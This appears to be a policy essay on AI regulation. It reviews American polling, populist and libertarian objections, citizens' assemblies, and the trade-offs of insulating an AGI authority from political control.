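| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use (Maryland) | 79% | 81% | 84% |
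| Government audits of AI already in use (Maryland) | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements (Maryland) | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| Formal review before advanced models' wide release (AI Policy Institute) | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Power to delay a model that security experts find dangerous (ARI) | Not asked | Not asked | 81% |
| Regulation by a bipartisan government agency (Harris) | 74% | – | – |

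A new agency therefore seems about as popular as tests and bans. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that battleground voters overwhelmingly want one. Liability rules also have support across the coalition. Hawley has proposed letting people sue AI companies over defective products. Nick Penniman, whose reform group Issue One signed the September letter, wants both liability rules and an agency that tests AI before release.

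The pollsters didn't make people choose between ways of regulating AI, so these answers measure support for regulation in general better than they show which approach people prefer. The ARI question also assumes that experts have already found a serious danger, whereas in a real dispute the company would probably say the experts were wrong.

None of these pollsters asked people to choose between officials a president can dismiss and officials he can't. The Harris question comes closest, since "bipartisan" suggests that neither party should control the agency. But people may just have meant that the agency should be fair.

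People agree much less when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Only 11 percent chose the president, who would control almost any federal regulator with the power to block a model. Annenberg's respondents preferred the federal government to the states by 52 percent to 15, but a third weren't sure.

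Support for a strong regulator may also depend on which party holds the presidency. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 44 percent of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent had little or no trust. By June 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to do so, reversing the earlier pattern (Pew Research Center, 2026). If Democrats distrust a government that Trump runs, they have a reason to want a regulator insulated from him, at least until they win the presidency. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found the same kind of reasoning about the Federal Reserve.

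### The populist case against a regulator

Some populists think a regulator would serve the companies they dislike. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, argues that companies and Democrats are using fear to gain power and money, and that the industry wants its regulator, in practice, to be an outside body that it funds. He compares the proposals to the government's response to COVID and would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to capture its regulators.

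On the left, too, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's claim that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

An established company can gain from a costly rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending thresholds.

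But the industry is divided over regulation. Investors and executives gave Leading the Future tens of millions of dollars to support candidates who favour light regulation, which suggests these donors don't want a strong regulator. Anthropic's support for safeguards might be self-interested, sincere or both. A rule that helps Anthropic can still protect the public, so it should be judged by its effects.

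The charge that the regulator would draw its staff from AI companies is harder to answer, because few people elsewhere have worked on the most advanced systems. A long ban on returning to the industry would reduce the conflict of interest but deter some of the people the authority most needs.

Many conservatives also fear that a regulator would treat opinions as safety problems and tell companies what their chatbots may say. A law limiting the authority to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons would give it less room to do so. Without a regulator, the government could still press companies to change what their chatbots say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

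Liability can't fully replace a regulator either. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses from it, apart from any insurance. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not the existential risk from AI.

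### Does public alarm produce bad rules?

Libertarians and many in the industry think frightened voters will get rules that do more harm than good. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want "heavy-handed" regulation. He hopes the threat of a presidential veto will lead to lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

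The data-centre votes give this view some support. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centres run services such as Netflix changed few minds, because those services already worked. Residents also had ordinary reasons to object, including electricity bills and water use. But blocking a data centre in one county doesn't make any AI model safer, and the company may build elsewhere.

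The Maryland survey is evidence on the other side, since people kept supporting tests after reading the best arguments against them. Public anger has produced both good and bad law. The thalidomide scandal led to better evidence about new medicines, while the Senate hearings on the tax service helped cause a collapse in enforcement. A scare can get a law passed quickly, but whether the law works depends on how carefully it was prepared beforehand.

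### Could the coalition agree on who is in charge?

Negotiations in the Senate suggest that a strong AI regulator would struggle to win support. Democrats want compulsory testing before release, and Senator Maria Cantwell wants the Commerce Department to have the power to write AI rules. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican leader, thinks the threats from AI are real but worries that this power could give the executive too much control. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can't reassure him by giving the power to an independent commission instead.

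Supporters of regulation also disagree about the role of the states. The September letter's signatories want states to remain free to go further than Congress. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) call for decisive action from Congress instead, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Companies that want a single national law could split the coalition by offering a federal regulator in exchange for overriding state laws.

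The coalition's leading politicians have not made insulating the regulator from politics a priority, since Hawley would use the Energy Department and Sanders would create a new cabinet agency. Many progressives would expect a first head appointed by Trump to favour friendly companies, and many conservatives would expect censorship from a successor appointed by a Democrat. Each side might then stop defending the agency whenever the other controlled it.

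A law with precise duties would avoid some of this conflict. Congress could forbid the release of certain models without an independent test and let state attorneys general sue companies that ignored the rule. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so the public could remove most of the enforcers, and no single president could fire them all. This would suit the coalition better than an insulated commission. But Congress would have to define the models and tests in advance, and AI changes so quickly that the definitions could be out of date within a year. Someone would need the power to revise them, and the coalition has not agreed on who should have it.

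## Can citizen participation make an insulated AI body legitimate?

Ordinary citizens could help an insulated authority decide what counts as a dangerous AI model. Experiments suggest that involving them makes people slightly more willing to accept a decision, even one they dislike. But the benefit shrinks or disappears if the government ignores the citizens' recommendations, and in one experiment ignoring them was worse than not asking at all.

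### Four ways to take part

| Mechanism | Who takes part | What power they have |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who responds | Officials may ignore them |
| Citizens' assembly | A group chosen by lottery to reflect the population | Usually they only make recommendations |
| Lay members of a board | A few appointed people from outside the field | They vote on binding decisions |
| Public input into AI rules | People recruited by a company or government | Whatever the organiser grants them |

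Open consultations mostly reach people who already follow the subject. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined how three governments asked the public about AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academics. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia allowed just over a week for replies and published its final plan six days later, keeping the structure and content of the draft.

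Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which reported what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group in response. But even a government that answers every comment hears from few people. Feinstein also found that reading about a comment process made people see an agency as only slightly more legitimate.

Lay board members have more power. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and at least half its members must be neither doctors nor scientists in the field. These lay members can question experts' assumptions before a decision. But ministers appoint them, and after years of working with specialists they may come to think like specialists. The public can more easily watch for this if the board meets openly, as the board of Britain's Food Standards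 Agency does.

AI companies have experimented with public input too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans were asked to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the rules that won broad support. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias in tests. The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into instructions for a model, but Anthropic decided what to do with the result. It later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI compared its own rules with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes.

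Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, would give public institutions the job of writing such rules. Abiri argues that a well-behaved system can still provoke a revolt if people don't accept its makers' right to set the rules, as happened with social media. The article proposes three principles:

- **Integration:** a body that people already accept as a lawmaker adopts the rules and revises them.
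- **Familiarity:** officials publish the rules in plain language, with reasons and a record of changes.
- **Contestation:** people affected by a decision can get an impartial review and a real remedy.

Abiri also wants officials to adopt the public's recommendations or justify departing from them. These principles are plausible, but they rest mainly on theory and on research in other fields. Good procedure can also win acceptance for bad rules. In one study that Abiri cites, describing a policy as lawful made people in China see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship.

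### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers invite people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. For an assembly on AI in March 2024, Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid replies, and 447 people took part, according to its Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

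Members next learn about the subject and discuss it. In Taiwan, seven experts advised on the reading material and suggested specialists for members to question. The 447 members discussed the options online in 44 groups, where software managed speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says an idea could advance only if a member persuaded the others in a group of ten.

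Finally, members agree on recommendations, often by vote, and send them to the government. The Taiwanese assembly took one afternoon. Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly had 100 members, who met over five weekends and produced 56 recommendations.

### Do people outside the assembly accept its decisions?

An AI authority would need acceptance from millions of people who never attended a citizens' assembly. Two experiments tested how such people react. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) asked 1,309 Irish people whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week. Each person then read an invented account in which the final decision went against their own view. Some accounts included an assembly that had recommended that decision, and others included an assembly whose advice had been rejected.

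In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) surveyed 3,102 people in Belgium, describing to them an assembly of 50 citizens that advised the government on how to spend €10 million on transport. The table shows how each kind of assembly changed people's ratings compared with an ordinary decision without one. The Irish scale ran from 0 to 10 and the Belgian scale from 1 to 7.

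| | Ireland: fairness | Ireland: acceptance | Belgium: fairness | Belgium: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Advice rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) | −0.64 | −0.53 |

In Belgium, rejecting the advice also lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. The Irish study found no such drop, possibly because its comparison group was disappointed too. All participants in that study first read that the decision could go to an assembly, and the comparison group then learned that none had been held. The Belgian comparison group read nothing about assemblies. If that explains the difference, the Belgian result is the better guide for a government considering its first assembly.

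Following only part of the advice may reduce support. When the Belgian government adopted one of the assembly's two recommendations, support fell by 0.15 to 0.32 points, depending on the question, though this result is more tentative. An OECD review of 55 real assemblies, cited by Van Dijk and Lefevere, found that governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40 percent of cases, some in 50 percent and none in 10 percent. If the Belgian effects held at those rates, the average gains and losses in acceptance would nearly cancel out.

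The Irish study is encouraging about backlash because the benefits came from people with little trust in politicians. Those with more trust rated the decision much the same with or without an assembly. A referendum had a larger effect, raising perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.1. However, participants were reacting to a short text, and 22 percent couldn't correctly recall whether it had mentioned an assembly.

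Evidence from Luxembourg's real assembly is less encouraging. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, surveyed 1,777 residents about five of the assembly's stricter proposals, such as lower speed limits. On average, residents rated how acceptable it would be to carry them out at 4 out of 10. Agreement with the proposals predicted acceptance far better than opinions of assemblies did. Among people who opposed the proposals, those who thought assemblies were fair were more willing to accept them. But the survey can't show that the assembly made them more willing, since some people may simply be more inclined to accept any official decision.

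People who take part in a decision may judge it differently from people who don't. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in AI-assisted group decisions cared less about getting their way than about whether the result seemed justified and transparent. One participant wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". An authority can publish its reasons for everyone, but it can include only a few people in its deliberations.

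### Ireland and France

Ireland followed its best-known assemblies with referendums. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians supported same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly, made up only of citizens, recommended legalising abortion, and 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018.

President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". But according to figures cited by Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53 percent of them, watered down or otherwise changed 37 percent, and accepted only about 10 percent intact.

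The Irish assemblies had an easier task. They offered voters a yes-or-no choice on each of these questions, whereas the French convention made about 150 proposals affecting much of the economy. Ireland's constitution also required a referendum for both changes, so politicians couldn't weaken them afterwards. When politicians had more freedom, they didn't always act on what an assembly proposed, and they ignored a proposal for fixed-term parliaments. An assembly doesn't guarantee a yes vote either. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly, although the government had changed the wording.

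Ireland's success is therefore evidence for referendums at least as much as for assemblies. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress would have to make the final decision on an American assembly's proposals.

### What have assemblies on AI achieved?

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in consulting citizens about AI. It held an online assembly on responsible AI in 2022 and joined the Collective Intelligence Project's Alignment Assemblies programme in 2023. A 2024 assembly considered how large platforms should use AI against false information and deepfakes. Its members wanted public evaluation standards and heavy fines for abuse, but disagreed about how far to rely on companies to regulate themselves.

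Tang says that more than 85 percent of members were happy with the resulting policies, that the policies became law, and that deepfake investment scams then fell by more than 94 percent. The ministry's report says only that the assembly's results would "correspond to" an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed, so it is unclear how much the assembly changed the bill. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry also credited its own AI scanning when fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000. The law and the scanning may both have helped, but the fall in scams is weak evidence about the assembly.

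Campaigners now want assemblies to consider more powerful AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the technology should advance. They argue that companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but fear that their rivals will carry on. Inspectors could check who was keeping to an agreed pace, and the assembly would be a witness that all sides could believe. This assumes that Washington and Beijing would trust such an assembly, which nobody has tested. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI talks. Local governments have started smaller efforts. About 65 Brussels residents were due to advise their regional government on responsible digital technology in autumn 2026 (Hannaert,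 2026).

### Could an assembly handle advanced AI?

An assembly's small size, which critics point out, is less of a problem than who agrees to come. Taiwan's had 447 members, one for every 52,000 people, but a truly random sample of that size would usually come within five percentage points of the population's view. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Taiwan texted gave a valid reply, and choosing among them by age and region can't correct for every difference. In a later experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that an assembly could substantially increase perceived legitimacy, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered. Organisers can pay members, cover childcare and visit people who don't answer, though this makes an assembly slower and more expensive.

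Whoever runs an assembly can shape its answer by choosing the question and the experts. Taiwan's ministry wanted to "understand and advocate" the use of AI to protect information, and it asked how platforms should use AI for this rather than whether they should. An AI authority might ask which models to license without ever asking whether it should have that power. A separate body could run the assembly, let critics choose some of the experts and allow members to add questions. These precautions make sense, but neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment varied who set the agenda, so neither shows whether the precautions would reassure outsiders.

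Secrecy is harder to overcome. An assembly can't debate a model's ability to help build a weapon if publishing the evidence would help someone build it. It could still decide in advance how much risk would justify a delay, and leave experts to judge whether a particular model exceeded that limit. A few members with security clearance could check the evidence afterwards, but everyone else would have to trust them.

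Assemblies are also too slow for emergencies. Taiwan held its expert meeting more than six weeks before the assembly, while the FRONTIER Act would give a verifier 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. An assembly could help write the emergency rules and later review how officials used them, but it couldn't decide in time whether to stop a model.

Finally, populist politicians can dismiss an assembly as another device for the elite to get its way, though their voters may disagree. *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025) cites research across 15 Western European countries in which the strongest supporters of assemblies tended to be less educated and to distrust elites. That fits the Irish result on people with little trust in politicians. But neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment included a politician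 attacking the assembly. Many people may also never hear of an assembly. The paper cites a finding that more than 40 percent of Germans had never heard of climate assemblies. It also reports an experiment in five countries in which reading about one did little to change most people's beliefs about climate policy.

### Control by elected politicians at intervals

If Zürn is right that voters most resent having no way to change a policy, a citizens' assembly addresses only part of the complaint, because it gives a few hundred people a say and leaves everyone else as powerless as before. Elected politicians could instead control the authority at set points and leave it alone in between.

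Citizens could start by setting the AI authority's mandate through their elected representatives. The British government chooses the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank decides what interest rate will meet it. A legislature could similarly tell an AI authority which dangers to prevent and how cautious to be. But inflation is a published number, while experts disagree about how to measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the legislature only told the authority to balance benefits and risks, the experts would still be making the political choice of how to weigh them.

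A published override lets a government reverse a decision if it takes responsibility openly. Since 1967 Canada's finance minister has been able to order the central bank to change its policy, but only in a written directive that the government must publish. No minister has issued one. The prospect of publicity may have deterred them, or they may have got what they wanted in private, and we can't tell which from the lack of directives.

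The law could close the authority after a fixed term unless the legislature voted to renew it. Texas sets such terms for most state agencies, usually twelve years. Critics know they will get a hearing, so they have less reason to seek abolition during a crisis. But agencies can also close by accident. In 2019 Texas legislators failed to renew the board that licensed plumbers, and the governor used disaster powers to keep it open. An AI company that disliked its regulator could try to delay a renewal vote until the authority's term expired.

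### A design that combines them

Participation and periodic control could support each other. An assembly can show legislators what people think after studying a difficult choice, and legislators can turn its advice into law and answer to voters for the result. One version would work like this:

1. Before setting the authority's mandate, the legislature holds an assembly of about 150 people, run by an office independent of the authority. The assembly considers how much delay is worth accepting to reduce particular risks. Legislators vote on each recommendation and publish reasons for any they reject.
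2. The legislature sets a mandate for eight years, long enough to include at least one national election in most democracies.
3. The authority decides individual cases, publishes its reasons and allows appeals to an independent reviewer. Its board includes lay members.
4. The government can override a decision by publishing an order together with the authority's warning. Secret details go to a legislative committee. The order lapses after 60 days unless the legislature approves it.
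5. After eight years, a new assembly reviews the authority's record and the legislature votes on renewal. If legislators fail to vote, the authority continues for one more year.

Suppose the authority blocks a popular medical chatbot because it gives dangerous advice about viruses. The government could override the block for 60 days, but voters would know who had done so and what the experts had warned. A temporary override wouldn't work for a model whose developer planned to publish its weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), because nobody could recall every copy. For such models, an override should take effect only after the legislature approves it.

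The Belgian experiment suggests that if legislators rejected most of the assembly's advice, the authority would begin with less public support than it would have without an assembly. Legislators should therefore ask the assembly only questions whose answers they are prepared to follow.

The design would be weaker in the United States, where a president could avoid publishing an override by replacing the authority's head.

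## Would an AGI authority be more exposed to backlash than other agencies?

An authority over artificial general intelligence would probably provoke more hostility than a central bank or a drug regulator, because it could take away popular products and would struggle to prove that it had prevented anything. Whether political insulation would still be worthwhile depends on how likely a successful attack on the authority is and how long the effects of that attack would last.

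### Compared with central banks and drug regulators

| | Central bank | Drug regulator | AGI authority | Effect on the risk of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Jobs and prices | Usually one medicine at a time | Jobs, security and possibly survival | Unclear |
| Visible losers | Borrowers or savers | Patients awaiting a drug | Users, companies and perhaps workers | Raises it |
| Evidence of success | Inflation figures | Trials and reports of side effects | Mostly disasters that didn't happen | Raises it |
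| Secrecy | Confidential data on banks | Trade secrets | Dangerous or classified details | Raises it |
| Expert disagreement | Forecasts | Interpretation of trials | Which dangers exist at all | Probably raises it |
| Source of knowledge | Regular reports from banks | Trials required by law | Mostly the companies' own tests | Raises it at first |
| Speed | Regular meetings, faster in a crisis | Months or years | Sometimes hours | Mostly raises it |

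High stakes could make people more willing to accept an authority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But high stakes also give politicians more reason to want control of the authority. Mukunda thinks regulating AI matters more than the Federal Reserve's work, because AI companies believe the technology could upend the economy or destroy humanity. A president could use the same facts to argue that only an elected leader should decide.

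The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 shows how many people a decision could affect. The government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't comply without disabling the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few drug refusals could affect so many people at once. If an authority tested models before their release, fewer people would feel they had lost something, because people rarely miss a product they have never used.

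For the same reason, some harms from delay would cause little anger. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back an advanced model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, since it might slow progress across the whole economy. If so, most of the people harmed would never know that the delay had affected them.

Workers, on the other hand, could blame the authority for jobs lost to models it approved. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. An authority limited to catastrophic risks could do little about jobs.

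Drug regulators also have better evidence of what they achieve than an AI authority would. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that these regulators know most of the ways a drug can go wrong and can use data from thousands of patients who took the same molecule to estimate risks such as liver damage. AI models are harder to compare because developers and users modify them after release. AI may also pose dangers that nobody has imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

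This uncertainty lets each side find experts who agree with it. In June the government was apparently worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the suspended models. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because the government's letter gave no details. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls by July 1 without ever explaining them. This kind of secrecy invites suspicion, but it occurred under political control, so insulation from politics didn't cause it. The evidence that expert disagreement itself causes backlash is weaker, since Feinstein's experiment didn't vary whether experts agreed.

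Bank regulators rely less on what companies choose to tell them. They see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter, and Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI in 2024. Hiring enough experts would be difficult because government pays much less than industry. Mukunda estimates that a researcher who could earn $1.5 million in industry might earn $150,000 in government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an authority that depended on those companies could share their unpopularity.

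That dependence might shrink if the authority could refuse approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Drug companies also earn most of their profits from new products, so they want to stay on good terms with the FDA. The incentive weakens after approval. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

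An AGI authority might also have to act before it could consult anyone or publish its reasons. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and had to shut the models off abruptly. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. But such restrictions can be brief. This one lasted less than three weeks, which gave opponents little time to organise.

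### Which majority would the authority face?

In Gratton and Edenhofer's model, majorities delegate when they expect to lose power but still care about the issue. American parties have good reason to expect to lose power. The House, Senate or White House changed hands in 11 of the 13 elections since 2000, compared with five of the last 13 in the twentieth century, according to Ron Brownstein, quoted in Political Wire's *rapid changes in power is the new normal* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Balance of power latest* that the Democrats took both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which raises the count to 12 of 14. Fiorina (2024), in *Historical Context*, finds seven different patterns of party control across sixteen recent elections.

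Public opinion on AI seems to change less than control of Congress does. The share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026, and people in both parties are concerned about its pace. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party handled AI better, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in another poll. A change in party control therefore need not bring a new majority on AI.

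Parties and voters could reach opposite conclusions about delegation. Under the payoffs in the 100-voter example, if a party has an even chance of keeping power and there is a 90 percent chance that AI will still matter, the party gives up one point now by delegating and gains about four later. A group of voters with an 85 percent chance of remaining the majority would gain at most 0.65 points in return, so it should keep control of the decision.

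AI will probably remain an issue, though it isn't yet a leading one. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters. The dispute could also shift from data centres to jobs or dangerous models.

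In the model, a cautious majority that is secure in power would rather keep the decision than delegate it. If its hold on power were less certain and the authority kept disappointing the same people, the likely result would be a cycle of abolishing and rebuilding the authority. UNSW BusinessThink explains that delegation is more stable when majorities change often and different groups gain and lose over time. An AGI authority would find it hard to spread losses this way, because it couldn't approve a dangerous model to make up for disappointing the same users the year before.

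### Would insulation be worth the risk?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance each year that a leader uses a politically controlled authority for his own ends. The chance that this never happens in ten years is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. Suppose insulation cuts the yearly chance of such interference to 2 percent but adds a 5 percent yearly chance of a successful assault on the authority's independence. The chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, in a given year and 49 percent over ten years.

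Insulation helps in this example, although the insulated authority still has a slightly worse than even chance of lasting the decade. Insulation stops helping when the yearly risk of assault passes about 8.2 percent, because 0.98 × 0.918 is roughly 0.9. At 12 percent, the insulated authority's chance of lasting the decade falls to 23 percent.

We don't know whether the real risk would be above or below that limit, and it would vary from year to year. American for-cause protection lasted ninety years, then failed for nearly every commission at once. The risk was probably low under most presidents and very high under one. A long-run average would therefore be a poor guide to an AGI authority's risk under a particular president.

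### When a captor inherits the protections

The example also assumes that every failure does equal harm, but some failures last longer. Suppose ordinary interference lasts three years on average, until an election reverses it. At the politically controlled authority, each clean year is then followed by an expected 0.3 years of distorted work (10 percent of three years). At the insulated authority, the expected total is 0.06 years from ordinary interference, plus 5 percent of however long a captor stays in control. The two totals are equal if captors stay for 4.8 years on average. If they stay longer, insulation increases the expected amount of distorted work, even though it makes failure less likely.

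Captors could well stay in control longer, because the agency's protections from politicians would now protect the captors' appointees. A Fed governor's full term is fourteen years. Under Senator Warner's July bill, the AI Risk Board would fill its own vacancies, so a board of loyalists could keep appointing more loyalists. Gratton and Edenhofer warn in their ProMarket article that majorities can use agencies to entrench their preferences when their hold on power seems weak. A leader who expects to lose the next election therefore has a reason to strengthen an agency's independence once his own people run it.

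Capture is harder to reverse when a president fills seats lawfully as they fall vacant, because the agency's legal protections stay in place and limit his successor's power to dismiss his appointees. If a president overturns those protections, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission, his successor is free to dismiss the people he appointed. Staggered terms slow down capture through vacancies, but they also slow down a successor's efforts to reverse it.

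Elections can't undo every decision, however. If a leader's interference lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, the next government can replace the authority's head but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Even brief interference could do permanent damage, which strengthens the case for making failure less likely in the first place.

### Attacks without backlash, and a few protected years

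Supporters of insulation can reply that a leader doesn't need public anger as a pretext for attacking an agency. The Trump administration closed USAID, which had no insulation, and dismissed commissioners whose independence few voters seemed to resent. If resentment of insulation causes only one of the five percentage points of yearly assault risk in the example, removing all of that resentment would raise the chance of ten clean years from 49 to 54 percent. If it causes four, the chance would rise to 74 percent. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the smaller effect better, because plans prepared in advance explain the administration's targets better than public hostility does.

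Political control can also produce arbitrary decisions without any backlash. The Cato Institute, a libertarian group that opposes an FDA for AI, complains that in June the government had no public standard for what counts as a dangerous model and settled the matter in private talks. It argues that even a formal licensing process would have given companies more predictable treatment and a better chance to appeal.

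Another reply is that a few protected years might be enough. If AI advances fast, the most important decisions could come early, and an authority that lost its independence later might already have done its main job. Suppose no attack on its independence can succeed in the first three years, because the politicians who created the authority are still in power. In the example, the insulated authority has a 94 percent chance of getting through those years without a failure, compared with 73 percent for the politically controlled one.

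This argument depends heavily on timing. New agencies seem to be most vulnerable in their early years, and fast AI progress would make control of the authority most valuable in those same years, when its decisions mattered most. If a leader captured it then, the protections for its independence would shield his appointees while they made those decisions.

### Findings and decisions

The case for insulating an AGI authority from politics is stronger for its technical findings than for the decision to build or stop. Whether a model helps an amateur make a virus is a question of fact, but the decision to delay that model is a political judgement about how much risk to accept and who should bear the consequences.

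*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) offers a theoretical basis for this division. It concludes that independent officials suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort. For tasks that redistribute money or opportunities, the best choice depends on what instructions the officials can be given, but politicians prefer to keep such tasks. The working-paper version adds that politicians do better when the public's preferences may change or a policy requires compensating the losers. A legislature could raise taxes to support people who lost their jobs, but an AGI authority couldn't.

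However, one of their criteria counts against leaving a decision to stop to politicians, who do worse when a few powerful interests, such as AI companies, have a large stake in the outcome. Their criteria concern efficiency, though, rather than public acceptance. Gold's poll found that voters in both parties want the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. An organisation launched by Alex Bores, who supports AI regulation, commissioned the poll. It is weak evidence about independent experts because it compared the public with billionaires, not with experts.

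Britain's Climate Change Committee shows how such a division can work. The committee proposes limits on emissions, and the government sets them twelve years in advance. In 2011 ministers considered rejecting its advice on one limit but accepted it. Politicians have since pushed back as the costs have become clearer to voters, but they can change the policy without first taking over the committee.

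In the June dispute, an insulated evaluator could have reported whether the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards gave attackers anything new. The Commerce Department could still have restricted the model, but it would have had to respond to the report. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", and such an evaluator could supply those facts.

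Testing models and deciding whether to stop them would be hard to keep separate if the law automatically stopped any model whose test score passed a limit. The evaluators would in effect be making the decision, so a company or president who wanted the model released would have reason to attack them. Legislators could reduce this pressure by requiring an elected official to confirm each order. But advisory agencies aren't always safe either, since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which only wrote reports.

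Findings about a model are easier to protect from political capture than decisions to stop it, because several bodies can test the same model. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations test the model's safeguards. If a leader captured one evaluator, the others could still report a danger. Sharing the power to stop a model among several authorities is harder, because they could give conflicting orders.
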